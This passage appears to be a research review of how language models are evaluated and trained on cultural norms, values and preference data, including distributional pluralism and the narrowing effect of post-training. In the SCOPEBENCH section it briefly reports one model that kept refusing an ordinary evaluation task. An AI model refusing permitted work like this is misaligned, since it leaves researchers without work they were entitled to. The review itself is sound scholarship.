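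Prompting in the local language helped modestly in a test on 16 societies and 30 scenarios, raising correlations across societies by .04 to .12. The models' answers also varied more between societies, but some of the added variation was wrong. For Claude Opus 4.6, this variation doubled from 0.41 to 0.82 of the real variation, while the correlation rose only from .24 to .29. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between their answers in either prompt language.

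The difference between students and the general population explains very little of GPT-5's low correlation with the survey. The survey's participants were volunteers, and on average 70 percent of a society's sample were students. The researchers compared students with the full samples in 54 societies and found that the averages correlated at .98. When they asked GPT-5 about university students specifically, its correlation with the students' answers was .30, compared with .28 for the general prompt.

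That check can't rule out other biases, since the non-students also volunteered. A comparison with nationally representative surveys is more reassuring, because the societies' averages on three sets of value questions correlated with those surveys at .73 to .85. If the same holds for everyday norms, a model that predicted every nation's norms perfectly would still score around .7 or .8, far above .33. But differences in everyday norms are small, so biases in who volunteered could distort them more.

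### Another national average

The Global Study of Everyday Norms asks about everyday behavior rather than broad values, but the test of models against it still uses each country's mean answer. A mean can hide disagreement about kissing in a park just as it can hide disagreement about abortion. The study's samples are also weaker than those of the World Values Survey. Its individual ratings could support a summary that shows disagreement within a country, which isn't possible with NormAd-ETI's single labels.

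### Local customs and norms for everyone

A model that knows a norm also needs to know whom it applies to. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPEBENCH*, collected 2,348 norms specific to a culture, from 49 countries, and 975 that they call universal. Researchers with close experience of each culture reviewed the specific norms. The universal ones come from human-rights documents, medical ethics, values frameworks and existing AI safety and ethics datasets. The benchmark distinguishes three errors:

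- **Scope inflation** applies one culture's norm to everyone, for example by telling people everywhere never to stand chopsticks upright in rice.
- **Scope deflation** treats a universal norm, such as the ban on torture, as a local custom.
- **Scope displacement** assigns a norm to the wrong culture.

When 21 models had to label each norm as universal or specific, none inflated more than 8 percent of the specific norms by labeling them universal. Deflation, the opposite mistake, ranged from 0.2 percent for Llama 4 Scout to 70 percent for GPT-4.1. When the models instead judged one country at a time, deflation almost disappeared and inflation reached 33 percent. The question format evidently has a large effect on which mistake a model makes.

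Some of those inflation errors may be correct answers. The benchmark assigns each specific norm to one source country and counts a "yes" for any other country as a mistake. The chopstick rule is listed as Chinese, but Japanese people observe it too.

Liang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 write statements containing scope errors, then judge how other models responded. One model kept refusing the task; the others accepted the error or added wrong guidance in 29 to 51 percent of responses. Models rarely accepted a local custom presented as universal (2 to 17 percent) but often accepted a universal norm presented as local (44 to 87 percent). Skill at labeling norms did not predict these results (correlation of .09). Agreement may sometimes be defensible, though, since a claim that people in Norway must not torture prisoners is true even if it leaves out everyone else.

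"Universal" here means binding on everyone, whether or not most people agree. The ban on torture would still be labeled universal in a country where most people supported torture. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophical and legal traditions dispute this position. The Global Study of Everyday Norms can show how widely people share a judgment, but not whether it has any authority over those who reject it.

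### Following a norm or describing it

NormAd-ETI tests whether a model can judge someone else's manners. A developer also has to decide what the model should do with that judgment. *Cultural Compass* (2026) checked models' own replies for violations of NormAd's norms, treating the norms as rules for the model.

Using social norms as targets makes most sense when the model is taking part in a conversation or writing on someone's behalf. An email to a client has to be formal or informal, so the model must follow some norm. *LoSoNA* (2026) tested eight models on 38 scenarios in which a group chat had its own norms. With an ordinary prompt, the models complied 33 percent of the time on average. A prompt that made them aware of such norms raised the average to 46 percent. Claude Fable 5 improved from 47 to 82 percent, but Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse. Because the norms belonged to particular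 groups, a rule for the whole country could easily have been wrong for them.

The case for following a norm is weaker when users ask about their own lives. Liang and colleagues mention a user in Indonesia who lives with a partner before marriage and asks for advice. The user may benefit from hearing that relatives or neighbors could disapprove. But if the model gave advice as though the user shared that disapproval, it would enforce a norm the user may reject. Rao and colleagues similarly argue that models should adapt to users' stated preferences rather than impose cultural norms. They also warn that users may see heavy adaptation as manipulative mimicry.

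A sensible default would be for a model to follow local norms in its own manners, where mistakes usually do little harm and the user can object, and to describe those norms when the user has a choice to make. But even manners can be contested, as when the local norm is to address women less respectfully than men. A good description should also include how many people hold the norm. NormAd-ETI has no such figures, and the Global Study of Everyday Norms can provide estimates only for its 15 behaviors and the people who volunteered.

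## Preference judgments from local annotators

A developer who knows a country's values and manners still has to work out how a chatbot should reply. For example, most people in a country may tell interviewers that God is very important in their lives, but the interviewers did not ask them whether a chatbot should mention God to a user whose father has just died. Supporters of preference data would avoid guessing by showing people several replies to the same message and recording which one each person prefers.

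Inferring which replies people will prefer can go wrong even when they have described what they want from AI. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity in a model, then had them rate real replies. Their stated priorities correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. The topics or the task design may explain some of this. But if statements about chatbots poorly predict which replies people choose, survey answers about God and national pride probably predict them even less well.

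### PRISM

The PRISM participants came from 75 countries and joined through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, in late 2023. They first filled in a survey about their background, their use of AI, their values and how they thought an AI should behave. Then each held about six conversations: two on any topic, two on something that mattered to them, and two on something controversial in their community.

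Up to four models from a pool of 21 replied to each opening message. Participants rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants could not see. The conversation continued with the top-rated model. Kirk and colleagues told the models to stay under 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings. They collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, each linked to a participant's profile.

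That link lets researchers see whose preferences they are looking at. For example, seven religious and seven nonreligious participants asked almost the same question, "Does God exist?", but they differed in which replies they preferred. Preferences also varied by region, with Mistral 7B ranking seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall and Llama 7B ranking seven places lower among those in Asia. No model satisfied a majority, and in the US sample the best one had only a 45 percent chance of being someone's favorite when it appeared beside three others picked at random.

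PRISM has samples of 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Its groups from other countries are smaller, and the whole project ran in English. A Mexican participant is therefore a Mexican who does paid studies in English, which most Mexicans do not. (Researchers later reused PRISM's questions in OvertonBench, a test of whether replies cover the range of reasonable views.)

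### What 15,000 people chose

Community Alignment, a larger dataset from Meta, grew out of a study comparing people's preferences with what models produce. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports the study, for which the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched national figures on age, gender, education and region, but they consisted of volunteers and were not probability samples.

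The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and "Who were the Normans?" Each participant saw 20 of them, usually in the local language, and chose one of four replies generated by Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had picked three of the replies by hand, one for each pole of a value dimension and a balanced one, and the fourth was Llama's ordinary reply. About 70 percent of the prompts used the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and the rest used individualism versus collectivism or views on gender roles.

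A secular-rational choice counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0. A person's score was the average of their choices. Self-expression and survival choices were scored the same way. Twenty-one models then answered the same prompts freely, 20 times each, and GPT-4o classified which side of the balanced reply each answer fell on. On the hand-picked replies, its labels matched the researchers' 80 to 91 percent of the time.

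People in all five countries were spread across both dimensions, while the models' English answers clustered around secular-rational and self-expression values. To measure the mismatch, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41 percent of people scored at least that high on both. The models leaned less strongly toward those values when answering in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved toward traditional and survival values.

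The five countries' scores were similar. The dimensions that separate countries in the World Values Survey did not separate these five on wedding toasts and travel tips, perhaps because such requests are rarely political. This is some of the best evidence for asking people directly about replies. A developer who made travel advice more traditional for Indian users because of India's place on the survey's cultural map could be adjusting for a difference that hardly exists in that setting.

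### What the 41 percent leaves out

The main analysis excludes every case in which someone chose Llama's ordinary reply. Americans chose it 61 percent of the time, Italians 53, the French 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35. If all four replies were equally attractive, each would be chosen 25 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues excluded these cases because the ordinary reply usually leaned toward secular-rational or self-expression values, so including it would have given that side two of the four options. With these cases excluded, the 41 percent is not the share of people who are content with what models produce now. Including the ordinary reply moved scores toward self-expression, although many people still scored on the survival side and the traditional versus secular-rational scores stayed balanced.

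The individual scores also rest on very few choices. About 14 of a person's 20 prompts concerned the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, or roughly seven for each. Once the ordinary replies are excluded, an average American has about three choices left per dimension. If everyone picked at random from the three remaining replies, scores averaged over three choices would still have a standard deviation of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the spread between people must be due to chance. If people often chose for reasons unrelated to values, such as tone, every country's scores would move toward the middle, and the five countries would look more alike than they are.

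### People cannot choose what they are not shown

The mismatch, whatever its exact size, causes problems for anyone collecting preferences. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One group would want a reply that affirms their faith, while another would want secular comfort, such as a reminder that healing takes time.

Suppose a model drafts four replies, all secular, and a religious annotator and a secular annotator both pick the warmest. Their records are identical, so a developer who trains on them learns that people like warmth. Recruiting more religious annotators would not show whether they prefer religious replies, because they would choose from the same four.

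Most preference datasets draw each reply independently, from one model or several. If a model gives a spiritual reply with probability *p*, the chance of getting at least one in a set of four is:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴

For the everyday prompts in the human study, an average of 15 percent of sets contained a traditional reply and 30 percent contained a survival one. If the chance of a traditional reply were the same for every prompt, 15 percent would mean that only about 4 percent of replies were traditional. At that rate, an annotator would need 23 independent replies for a 60 percent chance of seeing one, which is more than anyone would want to read. Making the model's word choice more random did not reliably help, since different words can express the same values.

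Zhang and colleagues addressed this with negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. They prompted one model to write all four replies at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a survival reply rose from 30 to 53 percent, although the instruction names neither. For the grieving user, the set might now include a prayer, a reminder that healing takes time, a suggestion to lean on family and some practical advice, so religious and secular annotators can express different preferences.

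Four in ten sets still had no traditional reply. The model also determines what counts as diverse, so annotators can't choose a perspective that it never produces. In a pilot study with about 200 people per country, participants could describe their own reply when none of the options suited them. This is slower, but it can reveal options that the model missed.

### What a model can learn from each menu

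To test whether the set of candidate replies affects training, Zhang and colleagues paired PRISM's opening prompts with three sets of replies: independent ones from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original ones from 21 models, and negatively correlated ones from Llama. For each of the four values, a GPT-4o judge marked the reply that best expressed it. The researchers trained models on these choices, and the same judge compared each trained model's replies with the original model's. A win rate of 50 percent means the judge's choices showed no overall shift. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B after direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training.

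| Value to learn | Independent replies, one model | Independent replies, 21 models | Negatively correlated replies, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |

Other training methods gave similar results. With negatively correlated replies, win rates were mostly between 70 and 90 percent, except for secular-rational values, where they were about 55 to 70 percent. The models already leaned secular-rational, so they may have had less room to shift further in that direction. Training on PRISM's original replies also helped somewhat, with win rates of 53 to 65 percent for traditional and survival values. However, one model instructed to vary its values did better than 21 models without such instructions.

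No human preferences went into these labels. The judge labeled replies only by how traditional they were. Zhang and colleagues answer that the judge's errors matter little, because the same judge did both the labeling and the grading, and the question was whether the replies gave a model anything to learn from. That defense works well for the failures. If a model cannot learn traditional values from labels based on that one criterion, it is unlikely to do better with labels from real people, who also care about tone and length. For the same reason, the successes probably overstate what human labels would achieve. Zhang and colleagues call their positive result the weaker one, because they tested it only on the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions.

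### The Community Alignment dataset

The dataset itself records human choices. A data-labeling company hired annotators in the same five countries at $28 to $90 an hour. In each turn of a conversation, they chose one of four replies and were told to rely only on their own opinion. In the first turn, three replies came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was Llama's ordinary reply. In later turns, all four came from negatively correlated sampling.

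| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 | 5 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per annotator | 6 | 26 |
| Prompts with at least ten annotators | None | 2,582 |
| Source of replies | 21 models | Llama 3.3 70B |

The 2,582 shared prompts are an advance over PRISM, where participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same replies. When ten people judge the same four condolences, a researcher can see that six chose the spiritual one and four the secular one. Annotators also explained 44 percent of their choices, which can help distinguish someone who picked the spiritual reply out of faith from someone who liked how it was written.

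PRISM shows how strongly people prefer one reply to another better than Community Alignment does. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that PRISM's 1–100 scores give the margin between two replies, whereas Community Alignment records which of four replies an annotator chose but doesn't rank the other three.

Community Alignment's annotators also needed some English, even to judge replies in Hindi or Portuguese, because they read the instructions and wrote their explanations in English. The full set of annotators did not match the target populations, so Zhang and colleagues also released a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education.

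### Liking a reply and holding a value

An annotator may choose the spiritual condolence because it is kinder or more specific than the other replies, not because they believe in God. How often do such qualities decide a choice?

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back for a blind comparison of four models, some of them trained on PRISM ratings. Every extra 100 characters in an opening reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjustment for length, participants still gave higher ratings to models whose replies were more specific, and also to those that were more flattering or too ready to agree. Whether a model took clear positions made no detectable difference. When participants both rated and ranked four conversations, the two methods produced the same favorite only 69 percent of the time.

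Flattery seems to matter less in Community Alignment. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that in the English part of the dataset, the chosen reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 16.5 percent of comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7 percent, with the rest tied. This may be because the four replies shown to annotators differ in their values but are about equally agreeable, so there is little flattery to reward.

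In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) also distinguish between the preferences a dataset can measure and those its annotators express. Their method finds features that vary among the replies, then checks which ones annotators favor. They found that PRISM participants disliked jokes and informality, while Reddit users liked both. Some of that difference may come from the setting, since a person can enjoy a joke on Reddit and find it out of place in a paid study about values.

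Preference data are good evidence of which reply people liked, but much weaker evidence of why they liked it. For many purposes, knowing which reply they liked is enough. A developer who wants to comfort grieving users does not need to know whether they believe in God. But the reason matters if the developer wants to generalize from the choice, for example by assuming that people who chose a spiritual condolence would also want traditional advice about marriage.

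### Surveys as the yardstick

Community Alignment was meant to free developers from relying on surveys, but the survey-based Inglehart–Welzel dimensions shaped most of the replies in the human study and were the basis for both the 41 percent figure and the goals of the training experiments. Zhang and colleagues defend this as a minimum test, since a dataset that cannot capture some of the best-known differences in human values is unlikely to capture subtler ones.

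Other researchers have also gone back to surveys. *PALMs* (2026) trained one model per country on Community Alignment and tested them partly on questions from Pew's international attitude surveys. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) used PRISM choices from seven countries, including Chile and South Africa, to train models that predict how much people will like a reply. It then checked whether these models ranked survey answers by their popularity in each country. If annotators' choices differ from survey answers because people want something different from a chatbot, a test like this counts the difference as an error.

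*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn survey answers into preference data. The survey answers came from 100 respondents in each of 20 countries. For each person, the model wrote realistic dilemmas, each with one reply that fitted the person's answers and one that did not. This produced about 500,000 synthetic preferences. Agarwal and colleagues argue that PRISM and Community Alignment mostly capture what people like in a generic assistant and do not isolate the values behind those preferences.

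They trained one model on their own survey-based data and another on Community Alignment, then asked people in India and Brazil which model's replies were more typical of their country's values. Indians chose the survey-based model 62 percent of the time, and Brazilians chose it 52 percent of the time, which is statistically a tie. The question favored the survey-based data, since Community Alignment's annotators had given their own opinions, not their impression of their country's views. Even so, training on real people's choices gave no advantage in conveying a country's typical values, and the survey-based approach already covers four times as many countries.

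### Preference datasets from other regions

Five countries leave out most of the world, and several newer projects fill some of the gaps. The largest, described in *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), is a French government website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. By February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes, and about 89 percent of the data was in French. The site has begun adding other languages, starting with Danish. Visitors do not need an account, so it is easy to take part, but nobody knows who voted. Many of the questions concern science and schoolwork, where a vote may reveal little about values.

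Other projects are smaller or rely more on machines:

- *IndoPref* (2025) collected human preferences in Indonesian, from what it acknowledges is a limited number of annotators.
- *Pak3H* (2026) had native speakers adapt test material for Urdu by hand, on the grounds that translated material carries English assumptions with it.
- *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) covers 22 Arab League countries. Software drafted the preferences, and human annotators checked those in the test set.

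These projects ask annotators different questions. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes CARE, a multilingual dataset in which native annotators rate replies from 1 to 10 for how well they meet cultural expectations. Community Alignment's annotators give their own preferences, but CARE's annotators report on their culture, so a secular annotator could honestly give the spiritual condolence a 10. Averaging CARE's ratings estimates what people think is expected, which can differ from what most of them would like to receive.

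OpenAI's CoVal dataset records people's reasons as well as their preferences. About 1,000 participants from 19 countries ranked several replies to each prompt and wrote their own criteria for what a good reply should do or avoid. For example, someone who ranks a spiritual condolence message first can add that a reply should mention faith only if the user already has. A developer could apply that rule to prompts that no annotator has seen, which the ranking alone would not allow.

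## Matching the spread of answers in a population

A developer can still use the survey without targeting the national average. Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as the people in its reference population do. In the invented country where half the people rated abortion 1 and half rated it 10, the model would give each rating half the time.

### Defining and measuring a match

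Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, introduced the term for a model that is as likely to give any response to a prompt as the reference population is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as:

*P*ₘ(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ *P*ₕ(*y* | *x*, *g*)

The left side is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x* when it represents group *g*. The right side is the share of the group that gives that answer. Researchers have to estimate this share from a sample.

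Suppose that 50 percent of a population choose option A, 30 percent B and 20 percent C, while a model chooses them 90, 8 and 2 percent of the time. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

½ (|0.50 − 0.90| + |0.30 − 0.08| + |0.20 − 0.02|) = 0.40

So 40 percent of the model's answers would have to change to match the population.

The Jensen–Shannon measure compares both distributions with their midpoint (0.70, 0.19 and 0.11). For each distribution, the calculation multiplies every share by the base-2 logarithm of its ratio to the corresponding midpoint share, then adds up the results. This gives 0.127 for the population and 0.177 for the model. Their average, 0.152, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and its square root, 0.39, is the Jensen–Shannon distance. Both run from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Some papers report the divergence and others the distance,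 and some use natural logarithms, so their numbers often can't be compared directly.

Both measures ignore the order of the options. For ordered scales, researchers often prefer the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale for the two distributions to match. A model can also score well overall and still omit a view. Wu and Bodhwani describe a group that splits 70, 20 and 10 percent and a model that answers 70, 30 and 0. The total variation is 0.10, but the model never gives the answer that 10 percent of the group chose.

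### Why post-training narrows the answers

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. When writers disagree, the best prediction gives each continuation a probability close to its frequency in the text, so this stage tends to preserve disagreement, at least among those writers. Developers then turn the model into a chatbot through post-training, which includes instruction fine-tuning and preference training but doesn't reward the model for matching those frequencies.

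In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions with each country's answer shares, to compare models before and after post-training. Every post-trained model they tested was further from the answers of Japan, the United States and Germany than its pretrained version. For Gemma 7B, the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answers and Japan's rose from 0.33 to 0.51. By comparison, the distance between Japanese and American respondents was 0.26. GPT-3 was a partial exception because its distance from the Japanese and American answers barely changed, and it moved closer to human answers on a personality questionnaire.

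The mathematics of preference training helps explain the change. Developers usually reward a model for responses that people prefer and penalize it for drifting from its starting point. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives what this does when people disagree about two responses. If a share *p* of people prefer A and the model starts out equally likely to give either, the ideal result of training is:

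*P*(A) / *P*(B) = (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/*β*)

Here *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose six in ten annotators prefer a spiritual condolence and four prefer a secular one. With *β* = 1, the model would give the spiritual one 60 percent of the time. With *β* = 0.1, a common setting, the odds of a spiritual condolence over a secular one would be 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model would give the spiritual one 98 percent of the time. With no penalty, it would never give the secular one, a result that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls preference collapse.

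Recruiting a more representative group of annotators would not prevent this. Even if exactly 60 percent of the country preferred the spiritual condolence, the trained model would still produce it almost every time.

Models often produce a narrower range of answers than their target, but not always. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' answers vary too much on some datasets, and that fine-tuning on examples can correct both too little and too much variation.

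### Spreading the answers out again

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's less likely answers more likely. At temperature *T*, software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example above, *T* = 4 turns 90, 8 and 2 percent into 52, 28 and 20, which is almost exactly the population's split. This works only because the model already ranked the options in the same order as the population, and no temperature could have put B first if most people had chosen it.

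Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested temperature changes on a small Llama model using American opinion questions. The average Wasserstein distance from people's answers was 0.22 at first and 0.17 with the best single temperature. Choosing a separate temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires knowing the human answers in advance. Fine-tuning on survey answers gave a distance of 0.13 on questions the model had not seen.

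**Calibrated value personas.** Temperature has a side effect on ordered scales: it pulls the average toward the middle. Abels and colleagues designed their correction to avoid this. Even when models answered from the value profiles of real respondents, known as personas, the answers varied too little, so the researchers adjusted the probability *p* of each response *r* as follows:

*q* ∝ *p*^(1/*T*) × exp(*βr*)

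The first factor widens the spread, and the second shifts the answers to restore the original average. (This *β* is unrelated to the penalty in preference training.) To test the correction fairly, they chose the temperature for each question using only the other questions. The test covered ten countries, nine of them from the edges of the Inglehart–Welzel map, and models from five families, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4. The corrected answers varied about as much as people's did.

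The correction depends heavily on the personas. If the options in the example above are scored 1, 2 and 3, the population averages 1.7 and the model 1.12. The correction preserves the model's average, so it cannot close that gap. It also cannot create two camps. If a model's answers cluster around the middle of a scale from 1 to 10, the correction can at most spread them evenly, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.9. The divided country had 4.5, so the personas would have to supply the two camps. Building such personas requires individual survey records, though Abels and colleagues found that a fairly small number of personas brought most of the benefit.

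In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on the share of a group that chose each answer to a survey question. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions from American surveys and about 70,000 pairings of a group with its answers. Given a question and a group, such as people living in the South, the model predicts the share for each option. The training penalty is largest when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people chose.

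Suh and colleagues tested the models on opinion questions kept out of training. A uniform guess across the options had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.178, and fresh samples of real respondents had 0.031, which is about as close as any method could get. Llama 3 70B improved from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094 after training, closing about two-fifths of the gap between prompting and real respondents. The gains carried over to a survey by another institution and to groups left out of the training data, such as people aged 18 to 29. A quarter of the data produced about three-quarters of the improvement. They estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times more data to reduce its distance from 0.096 to 0.07.

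Their comparison with an earlier method, Modular Pluralism, shows why the whole distribution matters. Modular Pluralism combines comments from several models, each trained on a different community's writing. It predicted the most popular answer better than prompting did, but its distance of 0.285 was worse than the uniform guess. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) presents a newer method that needs no survey answers for training. A model writes perspectives for different demographic groups, and the method combines the predictions based on them. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence was 8 to 26 percent lower than Modular Pluralism's.

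In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a model to match distributions it had never seen. They collected more than 90 tasks that each have many valid outputs, including individual people's survey answers, poems and random draws from an urn. Each training example describes the task and then lists outputs in random order, and the model is trained to predict only the outputs. It has to predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits.

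The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's answers on GlobalOpinionQA, which was not in the training data. Lower is better.

| Model | Pretrained | Standard post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning beat the pretrained model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost in one. Most of its advantage over an ordinary chatbot therefore comes from starting with the pretrained model and avoiding the usual post-training. Spectrum Tuning also raised the share of probability placed on valid answers from about 50 percent to over 90 percent.

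The tuned models usually scored below standard chatbots on general abilities, and they often failed to follow precise instructions such as "in five words". The paper raises the possibility that developers will need separate models for chatting and for matching distributions. Jo found that a model trained to match the answers of game-show survey panels also lost some of its creative ability.

### Answers from the same person

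Matching every question separately can still produce a population of implausible people. Suppose half of a country says religion is very important, and half says abortion is never justifiable. In reality, 40 percent hold both views, 40 percent hold neither, and 10 percent hold each one alone. A model that draws the two answers independently would give each of the four combinations 25 percent of the time. A model that treats the views as inseparable would give "both" half the time and "neither" half the time. Both models match the split on each question exactly but get the share of people with each combination of views wrong.

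In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) measured this with 143 questions adapted from the World Values Survey. He gave four small models the whole questionnaire many times and treated each run as a respondent. He then calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions correlated, both for these runs and for real respondents, and measured the overall difference between the two sets of correlations.

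A Mistral model that explained its reasoning before each answer gave the best match on individual questions. Its average answers were about as close to those of Americans as some Western countries' averages are to each other. But the correlations between its answers differed from the American ones by 1.62, while the human populations differed from each other by only 0.64 to 0.95. The model's answers were too strongly correlated, like those of someone who infers every opinion from one ideology. These were older models, but *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites several 2026 studies with similar results, including one in which neither personas nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey.

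In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) trained one model on the share of people who gave each answer and another on complete questionnaires from real people. The second model writes 16 candidate questionnaires for each simulated respondent. Software then weights the questionnaires so that the share for each answer matches the first model's prediction. It never edits an individual answer, so each questionnaire stays coherent.

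The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on questions from the European Social Survey that were not in the training data. The second column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence for single questions. The third is the error in Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer related questions.

| Method | Single questions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Each question separately | 0.024 | 0.363 |
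| Questions in sequence | 0.044 | 0.084 |
| Combined method | 0.024 | 0.078 |

A developer who already has complete questionnaires may not need a language model to match the spread of answers. As a baseline, *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method that generates artificial respondents with the right share of each answer and the right correlations between answers. A language model is more useful for new questions, which have no existing answers to fit.

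### Writing without answer options

Most writing tasks people give a chatbot have no fixed list of options, so there are no shares to match. Yang, Wenger and So (2026) instead used samples of human writing as the reference in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*. The tasks were listing uses for a rope, listing ten unrelated words, and writing short Harry Potter fan fiction. Software placed every text in a space where similar texts lie close together. A human text counted as covered if at least one model text lay within a fixed distance of it.

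Five open-weight models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, covered on average 35 percent of the rope uses, 39 percent of the word lists and 47 percent of the fan fiction. An equally large second sample of human texts covered about 89 percent in each case. The models did worst on unusual texts. In the fan fiction, they tended to cover passages with familiar characters, places and dialogue, and to miss those with fragmentary prose or characters from outside the series. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased coverage of the rope uses from 21 to 50 percent, but more of the models' suggestions fell outside the human range.

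Part of the fan fiction gap may arise because fans wrote for their own community, while the models responded to a one-line request. But the gap was even larger in the rope task, which was much the same for people and models.

Coverage is a weaker requirement than distributional pluralism, because a model could write every kind of story and still write the rare kinds far less often than people do. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) tested both on book reviews by grouping sentences that made similar points. Some models covered nearly the full range of points that human reviewers made but still underrepresented the rarer ones.

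### Harmful views and the choice of population

A model that matches a population will also repeat its prejudices in proportion. If 20 percent of people choose an answer that demeans a minority, the model should choose it 20 percent of the time. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their 2024 paper and suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers. In the earlier example, excluding option C would raise the other two options from 50 and 30 percent to 62.5 and 37.5 percent. This is a sensible fix for a public chatbot, but the target then depends partly on the developer's judgment, not just on the survey. It would also remove the answers that a researcher studying prejudice needs.

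Someone also has to choose the population, and it is hard to say what it should be for a chatbot with users all over the world. Suppose 80 percent of people in one country approve of something and 20 percent in another do. If the countries count equally, the target is 50 percent. If the first has nine times as many people, the target is 74 percent. The survey can supply the shares for each country but not the weights. (Even a perfect match to the total can hide large errors about the groups within it, if those errors cancel out.)

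### Simulating a public and advising a person

These problems are easiest to manage when the goal is to simulate a public. A researcher who wants to test a questionnaire before paying for interviews knows which population to match, wants its unpleasant views included, and looks at thousands of answers together. Suh and colleagues recommend their models for this kind of preparation, not as a substitute for human participants. Jo suggests forecasting how Californians would vote on a ballot measure. In both cases the researcher needs the spread of answers and, for any analysis that involves several questions, the correlations between answers too.

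A person who asks a model for advice sees only one answer from the distribution. Suppose someone asks whether to care for an elderly mother at home, hire a nurse or find a care home, and 50 percent of people in the country would choose the first option, 30 percent the second and 20 percent the third. A model that matched the population would recommend home care by the family to half the people who asked, even if their mothers needed constant medical attention. A user who asked twice might get two different answers. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, matching the population does not ensure a suitable response for any particular user.

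Variety in advice still has some value. If a million people asked a model that recommended home care 90 percent of the time, it could push many families toward the same choice. Matching the population would avoid that, but the benefit would go to society as a whole, and individual users would still get advice chosen at random. It would be better for the model to ask about the mother's needs and vary its advice with the answers.

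If the user wants to know what other people do, the model can report the shares. This may also be more accurate, since models in a 2025 study cited by Yang and colleagues were generally better at stating a population's distribution of opinions than at reproducing it through their own answers.

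## Presenting the full range of reasonable views

A model asked how to care for an elderly mother could also describe all three options and people's reasons for choosing each. The user would then see the disagreement instead of one answer chosen at random. This is Overton pluralism, under which a response should cover all the reasonable views on a question.

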